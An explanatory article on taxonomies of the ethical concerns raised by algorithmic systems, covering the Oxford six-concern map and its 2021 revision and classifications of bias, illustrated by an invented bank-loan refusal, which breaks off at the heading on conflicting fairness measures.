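# Taxonomies of the ethical concerns raised by algorithmic systems

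## What these taxonomies classify and how a good one is judged

A taxonomy of the ethical concerns raised by algorithmic systems is a set of named and defined categories for sorting what can go wrong when software makes or shapes decisions about people. An algorithmic system here means software that turns data into a score, ranking, decision or text, together with the people and institutions that use it, such as banks, employers, hospitals and welfare offices. Since the mid-2010s, scholars, companies, regulators and campaigners have published many such taxonomies, under names such as map, framework and typology. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify the risks of artificial intelligence, all but five of them from after 2020.

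These taxonomies are hard to compare because the same word often refers to different problems. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may refer to a model leaking sensitive details from its training data or to a citizen's freedom from government surveillance.

### How an algorithmic decision works

In an invented example, a bank wants to automate its small business loans. Its data are records of 40,000 past loans, including each borrower's income, debts and work history and whether the borrower repaid. A fitting procedure searches these records for the combination of weights that best predicts repayment, and the resulting formula is the model. Maria, a self-employed electrician, applies for a loan to buy a van. The model uses her details to produce a score, a 24% estimated chance of default. The bank has set its limit at 20%, so the software refuses her the loan, which is the action.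 The effect is that Maria has no van and turns down a season's work.

Suppose, too, that the refusal was a mistake and Maria would have repaid. Her score was poor because she had spent two years out of work caring for a child, and most people in the old records with a similar gap had lost their jobs. Any step can introduce a fault. The records cover only people the bank chose to lend to, the model treats a gap for childcare the same as one caused by losing a job, and the 20% limit reflects how many good customers the bank is willing to turn away to avoid a bad one.

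A manager who writes a rule by hand to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income can defend that figure, and a rejected applicant can check the sum. The model at Maria's bank instead learned its penalty for career breaks from the records. Nobody wrote that penalty as a rule, and it may change when the bank refits the model next year. An analyst can read a learned formula with five weights, but if it has thousands of interacting weights, perhaps no one can explain why Maria scored 24 and not 19. Hand-written rules can be just as unjust, but the search for the fault starts with the rule's author rather than with the data and what the bank asked the model to predict, as it does for a learned rule.

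### Concerns, principles, harms and risks

The schemes differ partly because they classify different things, so the same event, Maria's refusal, gets a different entry depending on the unit of classification.

| Unit | Definition | Entry for Maria's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | A type of ethical problem that may arise from how an algorithm works or is used | A career break was poor evidence about her |
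| Principle | A value or duty that a system or its makers ought to respect | Fairness, which the bank failed to respect |
| Harm | An adverse effect on a person, group, society or the environment | A lost loan and a season's lost income |
| Risk | The possibility of an unfortunate occurrence linked to building or using a system | The chance that the model refuses carers who would repay |

Small changes in the story show how these entries differ. If another bank had lent Maria the money on the same terms that afternoon, most of the harm would disappear, but the concern about evidence would remain. The risk existed before she applied, and a careful bank could have written it down without having refused anyone. A principle is a standard, so it is recorded as breached, and people may dispute the breach. The bank could answer that it scored every applicant by the same formula and that this is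 what fairness means.

Definitions of harm vary from author to author. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that follow from a system's deployment and operation, which ties harm to someone who experiences it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) also counts non-human victims, and says that no agreed list of harms exists and that writers rarely define the word precisely.

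Many published lists mix different kinds of item. Slattery and colleagues divided their documents into 1,725 entries and set aside 87 that did not fit their definition of a risk. One was "Governance - Regulation", which names a topic without saying how regulation would be a risk. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), produced by an auditing company, also separates a risk from the mechanisms that cause it. For example, a language model may leak personal data that a user typed in earlier or that the model memorised in training. Classifying both only as "privacy" would hide a difference in how the company rates them. Memorisation gets the worst severity rating once the model reproduces personal data in 30% of trials, but the threshold is 60% for data that a user typed in, on the ground that this user has at least some awareness of the exposure.

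### The tests of a classification

The literature on building taxonomies comes mostly from information systems and software engineering, and its authors are candid about how casually people do it. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed a taxonomy and found that 30 of them did not identify any method. Their own method starts from a formal definition:

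T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

A taxonomy consists of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For example, the first version of a taxonomy of mobile phone applications has a dimension for timing (synchronous or asynchronous) and another for the flow of information (to the user only, or both ways). It classifies mobile television as synchronous and one-way. Because each object must have exactly one characteristic per dimension, the characteristics in a dimension must not overlap and must cover every object.

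In Nickerson and colleagues' method, the builder states an organising question, called the meta-characteristic, before choosing any categories. Someone who sorts computers by processing power will look at memory and processor speed, while someone who sorts them by how people use them will look at the interface. Similarly, asking who could have prevented a set of wrongly refused loans leads to different categories than asking who was worse off, and neither set of categories is the true one. Nickerson and colleagues also aim for useful taxonomies and hold that nobody can define a best or correct one.

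A taxonomy also needs few categories to be usable. Nickerson and colleagues suggest, as a possible rule of thumb, the old psychological estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind, give or take two. Shelby and colleagues settled on five main types of harm, for readers who know little about the subject. Other taxonomies are much larger. The Eticas scheme has 70 active subcategories, and *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* lists more than 66 types of harm. Builders have reason to add categories, because with too few, users cannot tell different cases apart. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing applications built on language models, sensibly recommends splitting a category only where the parts call for different remedies. By that rule, the bank should separate refusals caused by misleading records from refusals caused by a strict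 limit, because the first call for better data and the second for a different limit.

A taxonomy also needs a procedure for revision, because new kinds of cases will appear. Causes of death show how much categories can change. A British table for 1650 recorded 696 people as having died of being "aged" and nine of grief, according to Bowker and Star's study of classification systems, *Sorting Things Out* (1999). International bodies have revised the modern list of diseases roughly every ten years since the 1890s. Few of the AI risk taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues read describe how they will be revised.

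Nickerson and colleagues' list of desirable qualities omits agreement between users. *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes* (Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen, 2023) includes it, as reliability, among seven attributes drawn from 324 publications, along with ways to measure them. Researchers measure reliability by having several people classify the same objects independently and counting how often they match (later work corrects the figure for matches that would occur by chance). They test completeness by counting the objects that nobody could place. Both measures require applying the taxonomy to real cases, which may be why builders so often skip them. In software engineering, Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen found that only 56 of 270 taxonomy papers considered any quality attribute.

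Taxonomies for AI have a mixed record here. Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, refined their categories by applying them to recorded incidents, though the people labelling the incidents belonged to the group that wrote the definitions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether outsiders can apply their categories reliably. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which classifies the risks of AI agents at work, checked that its 15 categories differed in vocabulary and meaning, then looked for each one in ten earlier classifications. This comparison can identify gaps in the earlier classifications but not risks that all eleven omit.

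### Why exclusivity and completeness pull against each other

These two tests are logically compatible. If refused applicants are divided into carers and everyone else, each applicant falls into exactly one class. The tests are harder to satisfy together when every category must be ethically meaningful, because a single case can have several ethical problems at once. Maria's refusal rested on poor evidence, put carers at a disadvantage, and came without an explanation she could use. A scheme with categories for evidence, unfairness and opacity covers all three problems, so her case belongs in all three categories. If the rules allow only one entry, the coder must pick the main problem and drop the others, and a second coder may well pick a different one.

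Bowker and Star describe an ideal classification as one with consistent principles, exclusive categories and complete coverage. No working system they examined met these conditions, and they doubted that any could. Some of the reasons are intellectual, such as disagreement among doctors about what a disease is. Others are practical. For example, a newly discovered species on a valuable building site may go unrecorded because of the money at stake.

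Builders of taxonomies have handled the conflict in several ways. One is to add a residual category. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk by who causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and when it occurs, and they include "Other" as an option for every question so that each risk they can code has exactly one answer. On the question of who causes the risk, 21% of the coded entries fell under "Other", including those where people and software cause the risk together. Maria's refusal, which resulted from both a fitted formula and a manager's limit, could easily be coded as "Other", and a reader would learn very little from that label. Slattery and colleagues' second taxonomy, which sorts risks by subject, lets categories overlap, although the coders still put each risk in the single most relevant one. *Large Language Models as Software Components* (2024) explicitly drops the exclusivity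 requirement for two of its dimensions.

A taxonomy can also turn each category into a yes-or-no question. A 2016 map of the field by researchers at Oxford names six concerns. Asking about each one separately allows 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and every case fits exactly one. This satisfies the formal definition, but it also turns the taxonomy into a checklist, in which the totals for the six concerns add up to more than the number of cases. That matters little to an auditor who mainly fears missing something, but a lot to a statistician who wants to know what share of complaints is about bias. Slattery and colleagues observed that many AI risk taxonomies put completeness first, which suits the auditor.

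### What categories draw attention to

Bowker and Star's deeper argument is that classification involves power, because each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable, and dangerous but not bad. People who work with a classification every day stop seeing it as a choice, even though it continues to shape funding, forms and search results. In 1997 the United States government decided to let people select more than one race in official data, though either decision would have made some people harder to count. People who identified as multiracial had marched for the option, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions important to policy.

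The same thing happens, less visibly, in schemes for algorithms. *Measuring What Matters* advises builders to concentrate on present-day harms, leave aside risks to humanity's survival, and base definitions on existing law where they can. This is reasonable advice for a company about to release a chatbot, but it means that an injury no statute recognises may never get a category. The intended audience also matters. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) cites Abercrombie and colleagues' argument that many taxonomies serve mainly researchers and policymakers and are difficult for anyone else to follow.

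Some experimental evidence supports the worry. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible failures of a system into branches. People were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams had left out, and a branch seemed more important to them when the experimenters presented it as two. Fault trees are not lists of ethical problems, but the second result suggests that dividing bias into six categories while leaving privacy as one may make bias seem more important.

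Defenders of taxonomies accept most of this criticism but ask what the alternative would be. Shelby and colleagues grant that a taxonomy of harms draws action to some issues over others, but hold that structured frameworks help practitioners foresee harm. In the study behind *Farsight* (2024), a tool for people who build AI applications, participants listed possible harms of an email summariser, used a harm-finding aid on a different product, and then listed harms of an article summariser without an aid. Those who had used Farsight found more harms the second time, though on average the harms were neither more likely nor more severe.

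People who imagine harms without help think of a narrow range. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms participants named into Shelby and colleagues' 17 sub-types. In the control group, three sub-types (damage to health, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy) made up 79% of the harms. Cultural harms and political or civic harms came up only among participants who discussed a story interactively. Storytelling widened the range, so the study doesn't show that a list of categories would have done as well. But it is evidence that people without categories don't consider all kinds of harm equally, and the researchers needed a taxonomy to see the gap.

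People who build a taxonomy can at least make its gaps visible. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list a third way for personal data to leak, from one customer of a shared system to another, but have no test for it yet. They leave its entry in the scheme empty, so readers of the audit can see that nobody has checked for this kind of leak.

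## The Oxford map of six concerns and its 2021 revision

Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues (2016) introduced the Oxford map of six concerns in *The ethics of algorithms*. The writers they reviewed often confused different ethical problems, for example by treating doubts about evidence and doubts about fairness as one complaint. The map sorts concerns, not principles, harms or risks. Mittelstadt and colleagues took the categories from an account of how algorithms work, then reviewed the literature to see what people had written about each.

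### From three premises to six concerns

The account has three premises. Algorithms turn data into evidence for a conclusion. That conclusion triggers or motivates an action, which may not be ethically neutral. And because the software is complex and works partly on its own, it is harder to decide who is responsible for the effects. Maria's bank fits all three. It computed her score from its loan records, the score triggered the refusal, and the analyst who fitted the model and the manager who set the limit can each blame the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave out routine tasks such as a word processor's search-and-replace, which also runs an algorithm but draws no conclusion about anyone.

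The evidence may be too weak for the conclusion, closed to inspection, or drawn from bad data. In the Oxford map, these three concerns are epistemic because they are about the quality of knowledge. Two more concerns are normative: the action may treat people unfairly, or it may change how people understand and organise their world. The last concern, traceability, comes from the premise about responsibility. It is overarching because a failure of any other kind raises the questions of what caused it and who should answer for it.

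Evidence is inconclusive when it makes a conclusion probable without establishing it. In *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018), van Otterlo imagines Facebook warning a user that a friend is likely to commit suicide, with a probability of 0.63. Even if that figure is accurate, 37 of every 100 such warnings would be false alarms. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, which adapts the map, adds that a correlation may be genuine for a population and still be a poor reason to act against one person in it.

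Evidence is inscrutable when people cannot follow or criticise the link between the data and the conclusion. Barn (2019), in *Mapping the public debate on ethical concerns*, used the map to sort British newspaper articles. The examples of inscrutable evidence include a letter to the *Guardian* about local councils that used undisclosed algorithms to screen their populations for child maltreatment. Secrecy was the obstacle in that case, but complexity can have the same effect. Jenna Burrell distinguished such causes of opacity in the same year the map was published.

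Misguided evidence comes from unreliable or slanted data, since a conclusion can be no more reliable or neutral than the data behind it. Barn's example is a program that used facial recognition to detect sexual orientation. Critics argued that it could have been responding to makeup, beards, glasses or the camera angle. Such a program may still produce high confidence scores, so evidence can be misguided without appearing inconclusive.

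An outcome is unfair when an action fails some standard of fairness towards the people it affects, regardless of how good the evidence behind the action is. *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), which revises the map, mentions advertising systems that showed higher-paying jobs to men more often than to women.

Transformative effects are harder to recognise, because often no single decision does any obvious harm. Van Otterlo applies the phrase to Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game that placed virtual creatures at real locations. The game led its players to take 144 billion steps, and so many went to one Dutch beach that they annoyed the residents. The extra exercise may have been good for the players, so it isn't clear that anything went wrong, but a fairly simple program changed where large numbers of people spent their time.

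To illustrate traceability, Tsamados and colleagues describe an advertising category on Facebook called "Jew hater", which had over 2,200 members when journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica found it. Facebook said that algorithms had created such categories from users' responses and that it had never intended this use. Tsamados and colleagues treat this reply as "agency laundering", in which an organisation distances itself from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm.

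### How six concerns became seven themes

Mittelstadt and colleagues used the literature review to add a second layer. They paired each concern with the ethical problem that writers had mostly discussed in connection with it, and linked the two with "leading to", as in "inconclusive evidence leading to unjustified actions".

| Concern | Kind | Theme | A question for Maria's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
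| Inconclusive evidence | Epistemic | Unjustified actions | Is a 24% chance of default enough to refuse a loan? |
| Inscrutable evidence | Epistemic | Opacity | Can anyone find out why she scored 24? |
| Misguided evidence | Epistemic | Bias | Do the old records show what a gap for childcare means? |
| Unfair outcomes | Normative | Discrimination | Does the bank turn away more carers who would have repaid? |
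| Transformative effects | Normative | Autonomy; informational privacy | Do people start to avoid career breaks? What can the bank now infer about their families? |
| Traceability | Overarching | Moral responsibility | Does the analyst or the manager answer for the mistake? |

There is a seventh theme because transformative effects lead to two, autonomy and informational privacy. The argument about autonomy is that personalisation filters out whatever a system predicts a user will find irrelevant, which narrows the information the user sees, and people need varied information to make up their own minds. Informational privacy is a person's capacity to control information about herself, together with the effort others must make to obtain it. Algorithms change this capacity because the value of data often becomes clear only after processing. For example, Maria may be happy for the bank to see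 her work history, but would object if she knew it could infer from a two-year gap that she has a child.

Privacy is not a theme anywhere else on the map. The placement suits profiling, where the worry is what others can conclude about a person, but it fits a data leak poorly. If a thief copies Maria's application from the bank's server, nobody has drawn a conclusion about her or changed how they see the world. The nearest entry for the theft is probably traceability, where Mittelstadt and colleagues remark that algorithms inherit the ethical challenges of handling large volumes of personal data. A data protection officer who used the map as a checklist could easily overlook data breaches, the most familiar problem in the job.

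### Bias in the process, discrimination in the effects

Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish bias from discrimination, two words that many writers use interchangeably. They treat bias as a feature of the decision process and discrimination as one of its effects, a disproportionate adverse impact on some group. Friedman and Nissenbaum had sorted biases by source twenty years earlier. Bias and discrimination can each occur alone. If the bank's model overestimates every applicant's chance of default by three points, it is biased but does not single out any group. Tsamados and colleagues add that engineers sometimes introduce a statistical bias on purpose, to offset another one in the training data.

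The reverse case, discrimination without bias, supports the map's most important claim, that a decision based on conclusive, scrutable and well-founded evidence can still be unfair. To see how far this claim holds, suppose the bank's model gives only two scores, 40% and 10%, and both are accurate for carers and for everyone else. The bank refuses everyone who scores 40%.

| | 100 carers | 100 others |
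|---|---|---|
| Score 40%, refused | 50, of whom 20 would default | 10, of whom 4 would default |
| Score 10%, accepted | 50, of whom 5 would default | 90, of whom 9 would default |
| Would repay | 75 | 87 |
| Would repay but refused | 30 (40%) | 6 (7%) |

A score of 40% means the same thing for both groups, so in that sense the model is unbiased. Yet a carer who would repay is almost six times as likely to be refused as a non-carer who would. The evidence in this example is inconclusive. If the forecast were perfect, the bank would refuse nobody who would repay, but it would still refuse 25 carers and 13 others. Whether that is unfair depends on a moral view about, say, who should bear the cost of raising children. Someone who thinks lenders owe people only an accurate assessment will see no remaining unfairness. The map cannot settle this disagreement, but it leaves fairness an open question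 even when the forecasts are accurate.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also conclude that better evidence can make discrimination more effective, since a bank that can predict who will take time off for a child can refuse those people in advance. They add that a cruder algorithm may sometimes have less objectionable effects than a refined one. Both conclusions weaken the common assumption that fairness is a matter of improving accuracy.

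Later users have not always preserved this claim. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) recommends the map for rigorously diagnosing ethical problems in industry, and cites a summary by Morley and colleagues. It describes unfair outcomes as actions that rest on "conclusive, scrutable and well-founded evidence" but fall disproportionately on one group. Under the original map, an action can be unfair even if it rests on sound evidence, but this paraphrase makes sound evidence part of the definition. Maria's refusal, which rested on poor evidence, would therefore no longer count as an unfair outcome.

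### What the 2021 revision changed

Tsamados and colleagues, who include two of the map's original authors, set out to update it. They searched four databases for English-language work published between November 2016 and March 2020 and found 4,891 papers. They selected 180 based on titles and abstracts, rejected 62 as off-topic, and reviewed the remaining 118 in full. They also drew on 37 other articles and books. They concluded that the six categories had "withstood the test of time".

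This support is weaker than the size of the search suggests. The searches combined words for algorithms with "fairness", "discrimination", "autonomy", "traceability", "transparency" and similar terms. Most of these name parts of the map, so the searches were likely to find literature that fits it. Neither "privacy" nor "safety" was a search term. The general word "ethics" will have caught some of the missing work, but the reviewers read only the first hundred of the roughly 93,000 results it returned on Google Scholar.

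The revision mainly adds remedies for each concern, along with reasons they may fail. Tsamados and colleagues reject the obvious remedy for inconclusive evidence, collecting more data, because large datasets offer more chances to find spurious correlations and because some relevant facts never become data. For example, a program that predicts how patients will fare can use their vital signs but not their will to live. They recommend having the data checked independently and using procedures that let others reproduce the result.

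To reduce opacity, they suggest that developers publish a datasheet with each dataset or model, as manufacturers of electronic components do, and that auditors test systems from outside. They also warn against treating transparency as good in itself. Too much information can confuse users, and people with better digital skills can exploit what they learn about a system, which creates a new inequality. Transparency is worth having when it makes another ethical practice possible, such as contesting a decision.

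One response to bias is to remove sensitive characteristics such as race or gender from the data. This often fails because other details, such as a postcode, stand in for the missing ones. It can also increase bias. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that predicts reoffending without data on gender will give women scores that are too high. Bias can also enter after the design stage, such as when a rural clinic adopts a research hospital's software that was designed around resources the clinic may lack. Tsamados and colleagues therefore favour trying a system in several settings before relying on it.

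On discrimination, they report that one survey of the literature found up to 21 definitions of fairness, and they describe four prominent ones. Anti-classification forbids the explicit use of protected characteristics and their stand-ins. Classification parity requires equal error rates across groups. Calibration requires that a score mean the same thing in every group. Statistical parity requires the same average predicted probability in every group. These definitions generally conflict. The invented bank above satisfies calibration but fails classification parity, because it refuses 40% of the carers who would repay but only 7% of the other applicants who would. In a study they cite of public attitudes to loan decisions, people preferred a calibrated definition, so the bank might have kept its model even if it had consulted its customers.

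The revision also treats autonomy and informational privacy under a single heading. Tsamados and colleagues argue that the two are closely linked, because a person who doesn't know what a recommender system holds about her has little control over how it shapes her choices. They add that individual privacy depends on group privacy. A system builds a user's profile partly from data about people who resemble her, so she cannot escape profiling by withdrawing her own data. Their remedies include involving users in design and using differential privacy, a technique that lets an organisation release data while limiting what anyone can learn about an individual. Facebook used it to share a dataset of 38 million web addresses with researchers. The single heading makes sense for recommender systems, but it makes privacy even less visible than it was in 2016, and it doesn't make the thief at the bank's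 server any easier to classify.

Floridi, an author of both papers, makes the boldest proposal for traceability. Every person or organisation that contributed causally to an outcome would bear full moral responsibility by default. The aim is to make all of them correct mistakes, so the proposal sets aside intentions and punishment. At Maria's bank, the analyst and the manager would each have to act without waiting for the other to accept the blame. Tsamados and colleagues have less faith in oversight by a single committee. DeepMind Health, a medical AI company, had an independent review panel with free access to its work until Google halted the panel in 2019.

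The revision classifies opacity inconsistently. In the diagram and the list of concerns, inscrutable evidence is an epistemic concern that leads to the theme of opacity. But where Tsamados and colleagues explain the normative concerns, they include "lack of transparency (opacity) of algorithmic processes" alongside unfair outcomes and unintended consequences. A charitable reading is that being unable to understand a model is a problem of knowledge, while being subject to a decision one cannot question is a wrong. If so, opacity belongs in both groups, and anyone counting epistemic and normative problems separately needs a rule for how to count it, which neither paper supplies.

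### A test on newspaper articles

Barn tried the map on newspaper reports that its authors had not collected. A search for "Algorithms AND Ethics" in the main British newspapers from 21 September 2016 to 21 September 2018 returned 117 reports, although the paper's abstract and conclusion both describe the period as one year. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, Barn read the remaining 74 closely and assigned each to one or more of the six concerns.

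Unfair outcomes made up 42%, inscrutable evidence 27% and misguided evidence 4%. If these are shares of articles, 4% means three out of 74. Barn found the low figure for misguided evidence surprising and suggested that public debate lacked sophistication, since most articles only asserted a risk of bias.

Another explanation is how Barn coded the articles. Barn describes unfair outcomes as "essentially a discussion about potential bias and discrimination", but on the map bias falls under misguided evidence. In one article quoted as an example of unfair outcomes, the complaint is about the process, that a workforce without diversity builds its unconscious assumptions into algorithms. Had Barn applied the line between bias and discrimination strictly, some of the 42% would have moved to another category, and the newspapers might have looked better informed. Barn also reports that the remaining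 concerns were "harder to delineate". This is evidence about the map as much as about journalism, because Barn knew the framework well and still had trouble telling some of its categories apart.

The abstract calls the study an "experimental validation" of the map, which overstates it. Barn was the only author and reports no second coder, so coder agreement was not measured, and Barn accepts that some assignments may be wrong. The study does show that a person can use the map to sort real texts and get an informative result. Cases can be hard to place in other schemes too. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, participants match ethical issues to the requirements in the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They struggled with this in early trials. According to the framework, the profiling of workers' behaviour may fall under privacy, fairness,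 transparency or human agency, depending partly on the evaluator's judgement.

Barn mainly criticizes the map for naming categories without stating how they are related. Barn proposed a diagram of the links, then tested whether concerns tended to occur in the same articles. Three pairs showed a statistically significant correlation: inconclusive with misguided evidence (0.305), inconclusive evidence with traceability (0.254), and inconclusive evidence with unfair outcomes (0.242). Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 9% of the variation, although Barn calls the relationships strong. Six concerns form 15 pairs, so if Barn tested them all, about one in 20 of the unrelated pairs would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The criticism is fair, and Mittelstadt and colleagues had largely conceded it. They wrote that the concerns form a network of dependencies,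 gave the effect of opacity on responsibility as an example, and left the other connections for later work to specify.

Barn also objects that the 2016 article does not document its literature review or follow an accepted method for one. The revision includes a table of search terms and results, which largely addresses this objection.

### Whether six concerns are enough

Mittelstadt and colleagues claim that the six concerns suffice to organise the field. They intended the map to be broad and open to revision, and acknowledged that it might miss problems specific to one kind of algorithm. The premises alone cannot guarantee that the map is complete. They establish that evidence triggers an action, but not that the action can go wrong only by being unfair or by transforming something. For example, a hospital's software, working from good data, might recommend a dose that harms every patient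 equally. The definition of unfair outcomes can be stretched to cover this case, because it allows people to judge actions by a variety of ethical standards, but the theme attached to it is discrimination, which this case doesn't involve.

The Council of Europe's adaptation provides a practical test, since its authors kept all six concerns and still needed more themes. They restated the seven for artificial intelligence, widened privacy to include groups, and widened moral responsibility to cover cases where many people share it. They then added three headings:

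- Automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a system's output because it seems objective, and to feel less responsible as a result.
- Safety and resilience, which deals with malfunction and separates a failure to work as intended from unintended side effects.
- Ethical auditing, or how to check a system for all these problems.

Automation bias and safety both bear on responsibility, so they can sit under traceability without a seventh concern. Auditing is a remedy, so listing it among the problems mixes two kinds of item. The adaptation therefore does not undermine the six concerns, but it suggests that the seven themes were too few. Safety fits awkwardly under a heading about blame, because preventing a wrong dose matters more to a patient than knowing who chose it.

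The map omits some concerns that appear on lists made for other purposes. *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (2026), a survey of research on what users complain about, lists seven: privacy, security, accessibility, transparency, fairness, accountability and safety. Transparency, fairness and accountability have close counterparts on the map, and privacy has a partial one, but security and accessibility have none. For example, a banking app that a blind customer cannot operate may exclude her without inferring anything about her. Mittelstadt and colleagues could reply that such problems come from software in general, and that they claimed to cover only those that arise from how algorithms turn data into decisions. That reply is consistent, but it means they claim the map is sufficient only for a narrower field than "ethics of algorithms" suggests.

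The boundary matters more now that much software produces text or images and leaves the decision to the user. *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) counted 130 ethical issues in the studies it reviewed and sorted them into 17 themes under five broad dimensions. The larger numbers alone don't prove that the map has a gap, since anyone can divide six concerns more finely. But the map's first premise, that algorithms produce evidence, fits a credit score better than a chatbot's poem.

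Tsamados and colleagues name one omission, the growing interest in using algorithms for socially good ends. That is a purpose, so leaving it out of a classification of problems is hardly a fault. The lecture *Against Ethics in Data Mining* raises a more serious difficulty. It cites the 2016 paper and calls the ethics debate an excellent starting point because it makes technical matters easier to relate to, then turns to social critique and the economics of data mining. Someone taking that approach might ask why a few companies hold the data that everyone else needs, or who profits when a bank replaces its loan officers with a model. Traceability covers who is responsible for a given outcome, and transformative effects could in principle include almost any social change, but none of the six concerns is specifically about who gains from a system that works exactly as intended.

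## Finer classifications of bias, opacity, privacy and responsibility

The Oxford map gives bias, opacity, informational privacy and moral responsibility one theme each. Specialists have divided all four further, in some cases twenty years before the map appeared. Classifications of bias sort the sources of a fault, those of privacy sort activities or risks, and those of responsibility sort the reasons why nobody answers for a harm. It is fair to apply the test from *Measuring What Matters* here and ask whether the parts call for different remedies, because a bank that learns only that its model is "biased" or "opaque" still doesn't know what to change.

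### Where bias comes from

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A credit program that turns down people with poor payment records isn't biased under this definition, because the discrimination isn't unfair. A random error that ruins one applicant's rating is unfair, but it isn't bias either, because it isn't systematic.

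Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from someone with influence over the design, such as a client who writes racial prejudice into the specification for loan software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from attempts to turn human matters into formulas. Airline reservation systems, for example, showed only a few flights on screen at a time, so any rule for ordering them favoured the carriers listed first. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their society differ from what the designers assumed. A cash machine with long written instructions works badly in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read. A designer can look for preexisting and technical bias before release, but finding emergent bias takes monitoring afterwards.

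Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, drop the requirement of unfairness. For them a bias is any deviation from a standard, and the standard may be statistical, moral or legal. Women hold 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering, which is a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be. One system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A developer might even train a program for allocating healthcare on data that misrepresent the present population, so that the program does not perpetuate an unjust situation. Danks and London distinguish five sources:

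- Training data bias: a self-driving car meant for the whole United States learns only from Pittsburgh, and picks up that city's driving customs.
- Algorithmic focus bias: the system uses information that it ought to ignore, or ignores information that would improve its predictions.
- Algorithmic processing bias: the learning procedure itself departs from a neutral one, often on purpose, for example to stop the model from fitting noise in a small sample.
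- Transfer context bias: someone takes the American car to Britain, where people drive on the left.
- Interpretation bias: a person or another program misreads the output. A "surveillance value" might mean the probability that someone is up to no good, or only that the system is unsure who he is.

Some of these biases are useful, such as a deliberate bias that offsets a skew in the data. In other cases, every option is biased by some standard. For example, when the law forbids a variable that helps predict the outcome, using it breaks the legal standard, but dropping it makes the predictions worse. Danks and London also consider a variable such as gender that is morally irrelevant to a job but correlated with a relevant trait that nobody can measure. They leave open whether an employer may use gender as a stand-in for that trait.

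Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that "training data bias" covers many distinct problems. They identify six sources of harm at stages from data collection to the model's use. The 2021 version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, adds a seventh, learning bias. It opens with two hypothetical examples. In the first, a heart attack detector misses too many women, and adding more records of women improves it. In the second, a program that predicts the ratings people gave to job applicants underrates women, and adding more records of women changes nothing because the ratings themselves were prejudiced.

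The table sets the three classifications side by side, using faults that Maria's bank might have.

| Fault at the bank | Suresh and Guttag | Danks and London | Friedman and Nissenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are accurate, but carers defaulted more because employers treated them badly | Historical | Training data, by a moral standard | Preexisting |
| Few past borrowers were carers | Representation | Training data | Preexisting, if loan officers avoided carers |
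| A gap in work is a poor stand-in for unreliable income | Measurement | Training data | Technical |
| One formula serves groups for whom a gap means different things | Aggregation | Processing | Technical |
| The fitting procedure aims at overall accuracy and neglects small groups | Learning | Processing | Technical |
| The bank tested the model on people unlike its applicants | Evaluation | No close match | No close match |
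| The model uses a characteristic that the law forbids | No separate type | Focus | Depends on how it got there |
| A branch in another country adopts the model | Representation | Transfer context | Emergent |
| Staff read a 24% chance of default as a verdict on Maria | Deployment | Interpretation | Emergent |

Suresh and Guttag themselves link historical bias to preexisting bias, but only where the bias consists of social stereotypes that the data reflect. The other matches follow from the definitions, and several are loose. For example, Danks and London count a deliberate correction in the fitting procedure as processing bias, but Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it bias because it is not unfair. Anyone who adds up "cases of bias" across studies has to check which definition each study used.

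The finer division of data problems is justified because the problems need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag describe the process as a chain of functions. A sampling function picks people from a population, two measuring functions turn their real qualities and outcomes into recorded ones, a learned function links the records, and a last function turns a prediction into a decision. Collecting more data changes only the sampling function. If the bank added 5,000 carers to its records, the model would reduce its penalty for everyone with an employment gap, but it still couldn't tell carers from people who had lost their jobs. The bank must change a measuring function to make that distinction, by asking applicants why they stopped work. The learned function must then be flexible enough to use the answer.

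Evaluation bias is an odd entry in a list of sources of harm, because a poor test lets a faulty program pass but does not cause the fault. In two common collections of test photographs, women with dark skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images, so programs for analysing faces could fail on them and still score well. The failures themselves probably came from the training data. Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories overlap, as do Danks and London, but none of the three classifications includes a test of whether independent coders would sort the same faults in the same way.

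### When measures of fairness conflict

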